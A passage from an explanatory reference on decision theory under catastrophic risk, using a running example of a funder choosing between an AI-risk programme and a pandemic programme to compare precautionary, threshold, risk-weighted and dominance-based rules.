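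Under a related rule, minimax regret, an option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative in the same circumstances, and the right choice is the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. This cautious choice can differ from the one maximin favors. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a chemical might save. The lake might also recover by itself or die in any case. Losing the lake costs 12 and the chemical's side effects cost 5. Using the chemical could therefore cost 17, while doing nothing could cost at most 12, so maximin favors doing nothing. But the greatest possible regret is 5 for using the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favors using it.

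Minimax regret can't rank programmes A and B either. If the funder chooses A, a pandemic that B would have stopped might kill everyone. If she chooses B, an AI that A would have stopped might do so, so the greatest regret is the same either way. If programme B had no effect on the chance of X, the rule would choose A no matter how little A achieved.

### When is worst-case reasoning appropriate?

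Few people defend maximin as a rule for every choice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defends it under conditions that he adapts from Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
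4. The threats are realistic.

AI fits the first condition well. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson says that we arguably don't even know how the probability of extinction from AI compares with other probabilities, and that experts' figures are only guesses. Pandemics like COVID-19 fit the condition badly because they have a track record. But no pandemic has come close to killing everyone, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about engineered ones. So the condition separates AI from familiar pandemics more clearly than from the pandemics that could cause X.

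The second condition is harder for AI to meet. Stefánsson observes that most people happily endorse AI research despite the warnings, because it promises benefits like fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction for faster growth, and so cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Some research on pathogens may fit the condition better. *Gain-of-Function Research* discusses precautionary rules, including strong ones akin to maximin, for experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous. Most people might lose little that they would notice if the riskiest of these experiments were banned, although the scientists who do this work would point to the vaccines it could help to develop.

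The third condition makes sense only if the option that maximin selects has an acceptable worst outcome. Neither programme has one, since both leave some chance of X. Gardiner's conditions therefore suit a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous activity better than a funder dividing a budget. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on the fourth condition. AI and engineered pandemics probably both meet it.

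The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid every option. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates his objection with climate change, where failing to cut emissions may kill people, but cutting them may cause economic changes that also do serious harm. Similarly, releasing a powerful AI system might cause a disaster, and delaying it might lead to the deaths of patients it would have saved.

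Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Its modest form requires regulators to count the full expected harm of unlikely catastrophes, including the social disruption that follows the first deaths. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The strongest form applies when nobody can assign probabilities, and it favours eliminating the worst case if that does not cost too much. Sunstein applied the principle to avian flu, climate change and terrorism, and it does not single out AI. The modest form is a careful expected-value calculation, so it favours programme A only if x is above 12.5.

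*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives worst-case reasoning a less crude basis, either risk aversion or pessimism when probabilities are imprecise. Both lead to rules that still consider how likely the outcomes are.

### Minimising the chance of extinction first

A lexical rule ranks options by one consideration and uses the next only to break ties. Suppose the funder first minimises the chance of X, and compares the chance of G only if two programmes tie. Programme A leaves a 5.40% chance of X and programme B leaves 5.48%, so the funder chooses A at any severity ratio. This amounts to maxipok with a tie-breaker, but without Bostrom's qualification that maxipok is only a rule of thumb.

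As with maxipok, any advantage is enough, however small. Suppose programme A cut the chance of X by 0.0200001 points and programme B by 0.02. Among people now alive, the difference amounts to about eight expected deaths. The rule would still rank A first, even though programme B would prevent eight million deaths through its effect on G.

The rule would also forbid much of ordinary life. Stefánsson considers a project that would raise global output by 0.1% but slightly increase the risk of extinction. A strict lexical rule rejects it even if the added risk is one in a trillion. He points out that people accept small risks of their own death for modest gains, for instance when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

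Still, the rule is consistent in that it ranks every pair of options, never produces a cycle, and respects stochastic dominance, although it violates the continuity axiom of expected utility. Its worst fault in practice may be that the funder almost never considers G, because exact ties almost never occur. Her choice then depends entirely on how much each programme changes the risk of extinction, which is what she knows least about.

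She could treat small differences in the chance of X as ties. Say that differences below 0.05 points don't count, and that she can also split her budget so that each programme has half its effect:

| Option | Chance of X | Chance of G |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 5.40% | 20% |
| Half on each | 5.44% | 19.5% |
| Programme B | 5.48% | 19% |

Splitting the budget beats programme A, because their chances of X are within 0.05 points of each other and splitting has a lower chance of G. Programme B beats splitting for the same reason. But programme A beats programme B, because their chances of X differ by 0.08 points, so whichever option she chooses, the rule ranks another above it.

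### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no reasonable version of the principle can serve as a rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He imagines a decision-maker who can rank outcomes and compare their likelihoods, but has no numerical probabilities. "Fatal" outcomes are those below some cut-off. His second and stronger theorem shows that four conditions contradict each other:

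- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, she prefers the other act.
- **Archimedes.** Some non-negligible change in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly balances a change in the relative likelihoods of better and worse non-fatal outcomes.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, she does not prefer the other.
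- **Total order.** She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive: if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.

Peterson takes the last three to be requirements of good decision-making and rejects the first.

Stefánsson later proved a stronger result, which doesn't need dominance. He also weakened the Archimedean condition. The philosopher Daniel Steel had objected that someone who can say only that there is "some evidence" of a catastrophe cannot say what would balance it *exactly*. In Stefánsson's version, a benefit need only make up for the added risk or more than make up for it. His proof works like this:

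1. Take any option that might lead to a fatal outcome.
2. By the weakened Archimedean condition, some increase in the likelihood of that outcome is acceptable in return for a better chance of ordinary benefits. The new option is at least as good as the old one.
3. Apply the condition to the new option, and keep going. Each increase can be too small for the precautionary rule to forbid.
4. Eventually the total increase is large enough for the rule to apply. By transitivity the last option is at least as good as the first, but by the precautionary rule it is worse.

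If one percentage point counts as sufficient, ten steps of 0.1 points produce the contradiction. The proof also assumes that the likelihood can rise that far, which is hard to deny. The same sequence could occur in AI development, with each new model adding a little risk and bringing benefits that seem worth it, until the total risk reaches a level nobody would have accepted in a single step.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts Peterson's logic but rejects three of his assumptions. First, Peterson's conditions compare the possible outcomes of acts, so the decision-maker has to know what those outcomes are. Many writers think precaution matters most when she doesn't, as when chlorofluorocarbons unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. A funder worried about AI might well say that she doesn't know the possible outcomes either.

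Boyer-Kassem also argues that the Archimedean condition contradicts the idea of precaution. If a fatal outcome is so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for it, someone who believes in precaution will reject the condition from the start, without inconsistency.

His remaining objection is that Peterson's precautionary rule counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One method has a 10% chance of killing the repair team through a single fault. The other could kill them through any of five faults, each with a chance of about 4%, or 20% altogether. Engineers following Peterson's rule would compare 10% with 4% and choose the more dangerous method. Likewise, if the 5% chance that AI causes X came from ten separate routes of 0.5% each, the rule would rate AI no more dangerous than pandemics.

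Stefánsson concedes that the simple rule makes sense only where there is a single fatal outcome to consider, but he thinks such cases are enough to challenge the full principle. If the full principle implies the simple rule in those cases, any problem the rule causes there is also a problem for the full principle. Peterson (2017) likewise maintains in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he can answer each objection.

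*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends both of Peterson's theorems to decision-makers who can't compare every pair of outcomes or likelihoods. The earlier theorem concerns a cruder precautionary rule, which allows either of two acts if they are equally likely to be fatal. Stewart shows that this rule conflicts with the modest principle that it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely, other things being equal. If two programmes leave the same chance of X but one makes G less likely, the crude rule still lets the funder choose either. The lexical rule avoids this conflict because it has a tie-breaker.

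For the later theorem, Stewart needs only one pair of options in which the one with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable, so the contradiction is almost immediate. I think the argument is really about whether someone would ever accept such an option. If they never would, they can follow the lexical rule consistently, but they have to let eight expected deaths outweigh eight million. Otherwise, they have to say how much benefit is enough to justify the higher risk, which is much the same question as how large x is.

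Peterson himself suggests keeping the precautionary principle as a guide to belief. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his version holds that false alarms are better than missed dangers and that every expert's view should be taken into account. Following it might raise a funder's estimate of AI risk more than her estimate of other risks, because experts disagree so much about AI. But she would have to take the most alarming views about pathogens just as seriously.

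### Setting an acceptable level of risk

A different precautionary rule sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe and ranks options within that limit above options that exceed it. Only whether the limit lies between two options matters, however close or far apart they are. Stefánsson shows that this rule can be transitive, unlike the rule that ignores small differences.

With a limit of 5.45% on the chance of X, programme A is acceptable and programme B is not. A limit of 1% rules out both, and a limit of 10% allows both. The rule therefore favours AI only if the limit happens to be between 5.40% and 5.48%.

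A limit for each *cause* of extinction seems more likely to put AI first. If no cause may have more than a 1% chance of killing everyone, AI exceeds the limit at 5% and pandemics are within it at 0.5%. The funder would then work on AI until its risk fell to 1%, which would take forty programmes like A if each achieved as much as the first. But this again ranks causes by baseline probability, and she could reverse the result by dividing AI into six equally likely routes to extinction, each within the limit at about 0.83%.

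Stefánsson proves that limits cause a similar problem even without such relabelling. Under a principle he calls sub-alternative dominance, a policy that is at least as good as another in each of its separate parts should be at least as good overall, provided the parts don't interact. A rule that sets a limit but allows some trade-offs below it violates this principle. In his example, a regulator may find each farm chemical safe enough to approve but the whole set too dangerous, even if no chemical makes another more harmful.

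A regulator of AI would face the same difficulty. Suppose she approves any system with less than a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. A hundred independent systems just under this limit would together have a nearly 1% chance of causing it. To avoid this, she would have to assess together every system that anyone will ever submit, which is impossible. She could set a total limit and divide it among the applicants, but then she would need another rule to decide each applicant's share.

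### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some rules keep expected value but disregard probabilities below a threshold. Law and policy do this with risks they call *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. Critics who regard AI risk as science fiction may have a similar rule in mind. A 5% chance of extinction would pass any sensible threshold, and even the sceptical group's 0.12% is more than one in a thousand. The smallest probabilities in the funder's decision are the *changes* that the programmes make, and a threshold for those can reverse the result:

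| The funder ignores changes below | What still counts | Which programme is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All effects | A if x is above 12.5 |
| 0.05 pp | A's effect on X, B's effect on G | A if x is above 10 |
| 0.5 pp | B's effect on G | B at any x |
| 2 pp | Nothing | Neither |

Programme A lowers the chance of X by one in a thousand. People regularly take precautions against far smaller probabilities, for example by fastening a seat belt for a short drive, so it would be odd to call programme A a gamble on a negligible chance.

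But if a hundred donors split the cost equally, each would change the chance of X by one in 100,000. If they all considered that too small to count, none would give, even though any of them would have funded the whole programme alone. Stefánsson makes a similar point about people who ignore small risks one by one and so end up taking more risk over time than they would want on reflection.

Ignoring small changes also conflicts with stochastic dominance. If two programmes are identical except that one removes an extra 0.01 points of extinction risk, a funder with a threshold of 0.05 points treats them as equally good. She could let the ignored effects break ties, but they would still count for nothing in every other choice. Stefánsson accepts that thresholds can save real people time and effort when they deliberate. That's a good reason not to investigate every tiny risk, but it doesn't give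 the funder much reason to discard an effect she has already estimated.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Thresholds appeal to people partly because maximizing expected value can lead to strange conclusions when the stakes have no limit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every alternative also has a serious drawback.

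They imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then exchange that for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 99.9% of 99.9%, and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by only a thousandth of its value. But after 50,000 exchanges, she has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die at once.

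There are three ways to respond, and a funder who wants a general rule has to choose one.

She can accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Maximising expected value commits her to this if x has no upper limit. Suppose programme A lowered the chance of X by only one in 10²¹, while programme B lowered the chance of G by one percentage point and did nothing about X. She would still choose A if x were above 10¹⁹. This hardly secures AI's priority, because she would abandon A if somebody described a less likely way to protect an even larger future.

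The decision-maker can be timid, which means that at some point she refuses to accept a slightly higher risk for a larger prize, however much larger it is. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be. In the running example, a ceiling of 10 on x would favour programme B, while a ceiling of 1,000 would still permit a value that favours A. The drawback is that, near the ceiling, she turns down a vastly better future to avoid a minute increase in risk. If the ceiling applies to the total value of the world's history, the value of saving people today also depends on how many happy people lived in the distant past, which seems irrelevant.

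A probability threshold is another kind of timidity. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the dying person accepts 6,904 exchanges and refuses the next, which would lower her chance from 0.10003% to 0.09993% and multiply the prize by ten. It is hard to believe that such a small drop in probability could justify refusing a prize ten times larger.

Or she can give up transitivity. She may then find each exchange an improvement and still think the last ticket worse than the first. This avoids both extremes but, like the 0.05-point margin, leaves her with a set of options in which none is best.

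I don't think the paradox settles much about programme A. Its probabilities are far larger than one in 10²¹, and a funder can be quite timid about remote possibilities and still prefer A. The paradox matters more for an advocate who admits that his programme will almost certainly achieve nothing and relies on the size of the future to justify it.

### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman found a way for expected value to break down without any exotic gambles. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he presented what he called the dismal theorem. Its reasoning, somewhat simplified, runs as follows:

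1. Society doesn't know how widely its future consumption might vary, and has only limited data from which to estimate this.
2. That uncertainty makes extreme losses more likely than they would be if society knew the spread. The probability of ever larger losses still falls, but slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. In the utility functions that economists commonly use, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
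4. If that value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything today to secure it.

Suppose the probability that consumption falls to 1/10ⁿ of today's level is proportional to 1/n³. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100ⁿ times as much to people that poor as it is today. The first four contributions to the unit's expected value are proportional to 100, 1,250, about 37,000 and about 1.6 million, and they keep growing, so the total is infinite. If each further tenfold fall were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, each contribution would be a tenth of the one before, and the total would be finite.

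Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. He showed that limiting how bad the worst outcome can be gives a finite answer, but that answer may depend heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

He also saw that climate change might not be the only such case. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems among other possible disasters, and suggested that each might deserve a similar analysis. He believed climate change was the more serious danger, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He had a better argument in the case of asteroids, since astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to estimate the probability of a large collision, and it is very small.

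So pandemics and AI are both on Weitzman's list. If each has an infinite expected loss, neither is worse by that measure, and the funder can't subtract one infinity from another to value a programme. She could cap the loss, compare the programmes, and see how the comparison changes as she raises the cap. If X is the worst outcome and its badness rises while that of G stays fixed, this is again the case of a very large x, and the programme that reduces the chance of X by more ranks higher.

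The losses may not be unlimited. Stefánsson cites the philosopher John Broome, who doubts that they are because "We are a finite species living on a finite planet". If Broome is right, the expected loss from each danger is finite, and the funder has to estimate x after all.

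## Does aversion to risk favour AI risk mitigation?

A funder who has settled on a value for x may still be averse to risk. She might save 49 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 100 or none, although the gamble saves 50 on average. Whether such caution favours preventing extinction depends on what she is cautious about. If she is averse to bad outcomes for the world, she has an extra reason to prevent the worst one. If she is averse to the chance that her own money makes no difference, she will avoid programmes that probably prevent nothing, which include most work against extinction.

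In the running example, a simple weighting of risk lowers the break-even ratio from 12.5 to about 10.1 if she applies it to outcomes for the world, but raises the ratio to about 108 if she applies it to the difference each programme makes. Both figures, and all the calculations about programmes A and B below, are this reference's own.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

Expected utility theory already allows some caution. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that the standard axioms don't require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved. A funder can hold that each further death is worse when many others die too. If badness is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 1.1, X is about 12.6 times as bad as G even when only present lives count, which is just enough to favour programme A. But this only changes x, much as risk aversion over consumption changed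 the value of averting a disaster in Martin and Pindyck's model.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that leaves the utilities alone and changes the weight of the probabilities. Under her risk-weighted expected utility, the funder evaluates an option like this:

1. She orders its possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is certain to get at least that.
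3. For each step up to a better outcome, she takes the improvement in utility and multiplies it by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome.
4. She adds everything up.

The function r expresses her attitude to risk. It rises continuously from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts as if it had a 25% chance, so she values a 50% chance of saving 100 people only as much as saving 25 for certain.

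In the running example, the outcomes from worst to best are X, G and no catastrophe, with utilities −x, −1 and 0. Moving from X to G raises utility by x − 1, and moving from G to no catastrophe raises it by 1.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding X | 94.6% | 94.52% |
| The same, squared | 0.8949 | 0.8934 |
| Chance of avoiding both X and G | 74.6% | 75.52% |
| The same, squared | 0.5565 | 0.5703 |

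Programme A therefore scores −x + 0.8949(x − 1) + 0.5565, and programme B scores −x + 0.8934(x − 1) + 0.5703. Using the unrounded coefficients, A is better when 0.001513(x − 1) > 0.013811, or x > 10.1.

The ratio falls because squaring magnifies a gain in probability more when the probability is already high. The probability of avoiding X is around 95%, so squaring multiplies Programme A's advantage there by 1.89. The probability of avoiding any catastrophe is around 75%, so squaring multiplies Programme B's advantage there by only 1.50.

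With p², the funder still chooses programme B if only present lives count, because x is then 10. With any exponent above about 2.06, she chooses programme A. A sufficiently cautious person can therefore put AI first without giving any weight to future generations, while someone maximising expected value could not on these figures. Her reason is not specific to AI, since the same caution would favour the pandemic programme if it removed more of the chance of X.

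It also matters whether survival counts as avoiding something terrible or as gaining something wonderful. According to Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Buchak applied her theory to both cases in a 2019 lecture. She concluded that a donor has to choose reducing the chance of extinction over improving people's health today, but has to choose health over raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. This kind of caution favours programmes that make AI less likely to kill everyone, but not those that make it more likely to bring about a utopia.

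### Aversion to making no difference

Now suppose the funder applies r to the difference her money makes. Programme A has a 0.1% chance of preventing X, and programme B has a 1% chance of preventing G and a 0.02% chance of preventing X, so either programme will most likely change nothing. Assume for now that neither can do harm, so the worst difference she can make is zero.

With r(p) = p², programme A is worth 0.001²·x. Programme B has a 1.02% chance of making a difference of at least 1 and a 0.02% chance of making a difference of x, so it is worth 0.0102² + 0.0002²(x − 1). Programme A is better only when x is above 108.

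Squaring a small probability makes it very much smaller. Programme B is ten times as likely to prevent G as programme A is to prevent X, and after squaring that becomes a hundred times. The two kinds of aversion move further apart as the exponent rises:

| Weighting r(p) | Break-even ratio, averse to bad outcomes | Break-even ratio, averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
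| p¹·⁵ | 11.2 | 36 |
| p² | 10.1 | 108 |
| p³ | 8.2 | 1,070 |

The possibility of doing harm matters even more. Suppose that research funded under programme A has a 0.2% chance of preventing X but also a 0.1% chance of causing it, for example by speeding up dangerous systems. The chance of X still falls by 0.1 percentage points overall, so a funder who looks only at outcomes values the programme as before. A funder who applies p² to the difference she makes values it at about −0.002x, which is worse than doing nothing however large x is. She would prefer doing nothing if the chance of causing X were anything above about one in 500,000.

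### What happened when researchers modelled both

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examined these attitudes in a project on alternatives to expected value. Its *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes aversion to bad outcomes, to making no difference, and to unknown probabilities. The researchers expected aversion to bad outcomes to favour work on existential risk and to count against "moonshots", which have a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

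Laura Duffy analysed the question quantitatively in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. She compared projects to reduce existential risk with malaria nets and with campaigns for farmed animals, so her results don't rank AI against pandemics. But they show how much the choice of criterion matters when deciding whether to fund existential risk work at all.

Each of her twelve hypothetical projects costs $100 million. She counted only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years, to see whether the case holds without relying on a vast future. The projects differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely an effect is to be good, how much harm they do if they backfire, and how much they lower the risk if they succeed. She measured this reduction in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

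In three of the projects, a success removes between 1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars. The table gives their scores on a logarithmic scale, where each additional point means ten times as much value per dollar. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing.

| Use of the money | Expected value | Averse to no difference, Buchak's weighting | Averse to no difference, weighted-linear | Credit for changing the probability | Averse to bad outcomes |
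|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of an effect, 90% of effects good | 2.6 | about 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 90% chance of an effect, 55% of effects good | 2.3 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20% chance of an effect, 55% of effects good | 1.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight for hens | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

"Weighted-linear" utility also models this aversion, by giving less weight to large gains. Under both models, even a low level of aversion makes every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. The reliable project is still better than doing nothing under one model and has a value of roughly zero under the other.

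The fifth column gives a donor credit for lowering the chance of extinction, even if extinction would never have happened, and applies a mild penalty for uncertainty about the size of the reduction. On this measure, the reliable project keeps nearly all its value, and the project that often backfires keeps much of it. Much of the lost value in the third and fourth columns therefore comes from giving credit only when the donor actually prevents a catastrophe.

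Duffy writes that aversion to bad outcomes strengthens the case for existential risk work relative to other causes, but her table doesn't clearly support this. The reliable project is about twenty times as good as malaria nets under expected value, but only about two and a half times as good under aversion to bad outcomes. This may be because the weighting counts the lives of later generations partly as a gain, which it discounts, and not only as a loss to avoid.

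Duffy's inputs are largely judgements, and she warns against reading much into differences of less than a factor of ten. Her figures are still a useful check on the running example. If programme A costs $100 million, it removes 100 basis points per billion dollars. Duffy described a project that was expected to remove 72 basis points per billion as implausible.

### Whose difference should count?

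Many donors usually fund a programme together, which creates a problem for anyone who applies r only to the difference she makes herself. Suppose only present lives count. A single funder who uses p² values programme A at 0.001² × 8 billion, or 8,000 lives saved for certain. Now let a hundred donors share the cost equally, so that each lowers the chance of X by one in 100,000. Each values her share at 0.00001² × 8 billion, or 0.8 of a life, and would rather save one person for certain. Together they save a hundred people and turn down a programme that any one of them would have preferred to saving several thousand if she had paid for all of it.

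Probability thresholds led to the same problem. Aversion to bad outcomes mostly avoids it, because each donor considers the chance that anyone causes or prevents X. Funding a hundredth of the programme is worth almost a hundredth as much as funding all of it.

Donors who care about the difference they themselves make can also leave the people in danger worse off by any standard those people hold. Suppose twelve miners are trapped, a shaft is as likely to flood as to stay dry, and a donor can pay for one of two rescue teams.

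| Miners who survive | Shaft floods | Shaft stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| No team | 0 | 10 |
| Local team | 8 | 12 |
| Specialist team | 12 | 10 |

The local team saves either eight people or two, and the specialists save either twelve or none, with a 50% chance of each outcome. With p², the donor values the local team at 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.5 and the specialists at 0.25 × 12 = 3, so she pays for the local team. Both teams give a 50% chance that all twelve miners survive. Otherwise, ten survive if she sends the specialists and only eight if she sends the local team. The specialists' rescue therefore stochastically dominates the local team's, but she rejects it because her money might save no one.

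Someone might defend the donor by appealing to the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. That difference gives her a recognisable moral reason to refuse to fund research that might cause a catastrophe, whether or not she wants to be the one who saves people. But it supports only caution about programmes that might backfire, not a general dislike of programmes that might prove unnecessary. She is free to want her gift to have a visible result, but it's hard to see why anyone else should treat that wish as a reason to put pandemics ahead of AI.

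Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people should consider each choice as part of a series of decisions, and that over a long series all but the most risk-averse would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value. This argument works best when the gambles are independent, so that gains on some offset losses on others. Donations to prevent extinction from AI are not independent in this way, because either everyone survives or nobody does, and no later success could make up for extinction. Zhao's argument is therefore stronger against risk aversion in ordinary charity than against risk aversion in these donations.

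### If the future could be worse than extinction

In the running example, X is the worst thing that can happen. If some futures are worse than X, aversion to bad outcomes might count against preventing extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, develops this argument with four possible futures, measuring value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column below, calculated from his figures, gives each future's weight under r(p) = p¹·⁵.

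| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which painlessly raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Under expected value, the Happy Future Fund is far better, and a donation to it is worth about a billion years of happy life.

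With the exponent of 1.5, the result reverses. The happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one but has only about a fifth of its weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, and the donor cares more about the added chance of misery, so she should give to the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew describes her risk aversion as moderate. She would take 36 for certain over an even chance of 100.

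Pettigrew also has an argument that covers people who are not risk-averse. A climber leading seven others on a rope must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. She can't consult them, but knows that three of the eight would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should go down, because someone who exposes others to possible harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He suggests that, since most people are risk-averse, everyone may have reason to choose the Quiet End Foundation. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future*, reports that Buchak holds a stronger view, on which a high degree of risk avoidance is the moral default, especially for decisions that mainly affect future people.

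He does not recommend giving to such a charity. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and that many readers will take the argument as refuting one of its premises.

This result could fail if the happy future contains goods, such as art and knowledge, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. Pettigrew finds that, with an exponent of 1.5, these goods would have to make the happy future about two and a half times as valuable to change it. With an exponent of 1.6, even eight times is not enough. He reports that the result depends on the probability of the miserable future but not on the probability of extinction. If the miserable future's probability were below about one in 24 million, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 would support the Happy Future Fund again. The evidence can't show that one in ten million is a better estimate than one in 24 million.

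Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it would be better to shift the same amount of probability from a miserable future to a mediocre or happy one, for instance by working against permanent totalitarianism. Real attempts to cause extinction would also cause suffering. A war, or a reckless race to advanced AI, might leave survivors in the kind of future the donor fears.

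They also reject the argument about other people's caution. The climber's duty to go down may come from a duty not to impose serious risks without consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is. Decisions about the distant future also affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would face a risky life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a safe life and grow up bold. The argument then implies that whichever she does, she should have done the other, because the cautious child's attitude would favour waiting and the bold child's would favour the gamble.

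Their last example is a problem for Buchak's rule itself. Suppose that our planet and another each have a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100, and a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and that all surviving civilisations share the same outcome. With p², this gamble is worth −2 on one planet, so the rule favours extinction, worth 0. Humanity can end itself at once, or first wait to see if it can reach the other planet and prevent the gamble there too, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Waiting seems clearly better for someone who thinks the gamble unacceptable. Yet ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because waiting adds a middle outcome, worth 0, that takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia.

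The replies from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh defeat the practical conclusion, but Pettigrew's point about worse futures still affects the choice between programmes. Programme A saves more worlds than programme B, so it exposes more people to whatever comes afterwards. An AI programme that prevents permanent tyranny would do better under this kind of caution than one that only prevents extinction. The same is true of any programme against tyranny, whether or not AI is involved.

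### What dominance can settle

When one option stochastically dominates another, the funder doesn't need to decide how averse to bad outcomes she is, since Buchak's rule and expected value both rank the dominating option higher. But neither programme dominates in the running example, because A leaves a lower chance of X than B does but a higher chance of at least one catastrophe.

Programme A would dominate if it lowered the chance of any catastrophe by 1.02 points instead of 0.1. It could do so if a side effect on pandemics also lowered the chance of G by 0.92 points. Programme B is closer to dominating, because it would need to lower the chance of X by 0.1 points instead of 0.02 while keeping its full effect on G.

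Tarsney argues that dominance applies far more often than this suggests. He assumes that the funder cares about the total value of the world, most of which she can't affect and knows little about. The part she can't affect includes the lives of past people and perhaps of creatures on other planets. He calls her uncertainty about that part "background uncertainty" and assumes it is independent of what she does.

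In one of his examples, she can save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Neither option dominates, because the certain option gives a better chance of saving at least one person, and the gamble gives a better chance of saving three. If an uncertain number of other good lives is added to each outcome, the number she must save to reach a given total depends on a number she doesn't know. If that unknown number follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with exponential tails, and lies on average about 2.1 lives or more from its centre, the gamble dominates, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every total and a better chance of reaching some.

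Tarsney proves a general version of this. If the tails of the background distribution are exponential or heavier, an option with a higher expected value will dominate the alternative once the background uncertainty is large enough. He also proves that dominance requires more background uncertainty when the higher expected value depends on a smaller probability of a more extreme result.

The running example shows both effects. With a Laplace background and an x of 50, programme A dominates programme B once the background's average distance from its centre reaches about 12 times the badness of G. That is roughly the badness of ten billion deaths, and anyone who counts all the value in the universe is surely more uncertain than that. If x is 10, programme B dominates instead, once the average distance reaches about 21 times the badness of G. But suppose programme A lowered the chance of X by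 only one in a million, while programme B still lowered the chance of G by one percentage point and did nothing about X. Even with an x of 625,000, programme A would dominate only once the average distance reached about 10,000 times the badness of G.

Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible whenever no other option dominates it. Under this rule, a funder may refuse a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but often has to follow expected value when the probabilities are larger. The rule rests on weaker premises than the usual axioms, and avoids both recklessness and an arbitrary probability threshold.

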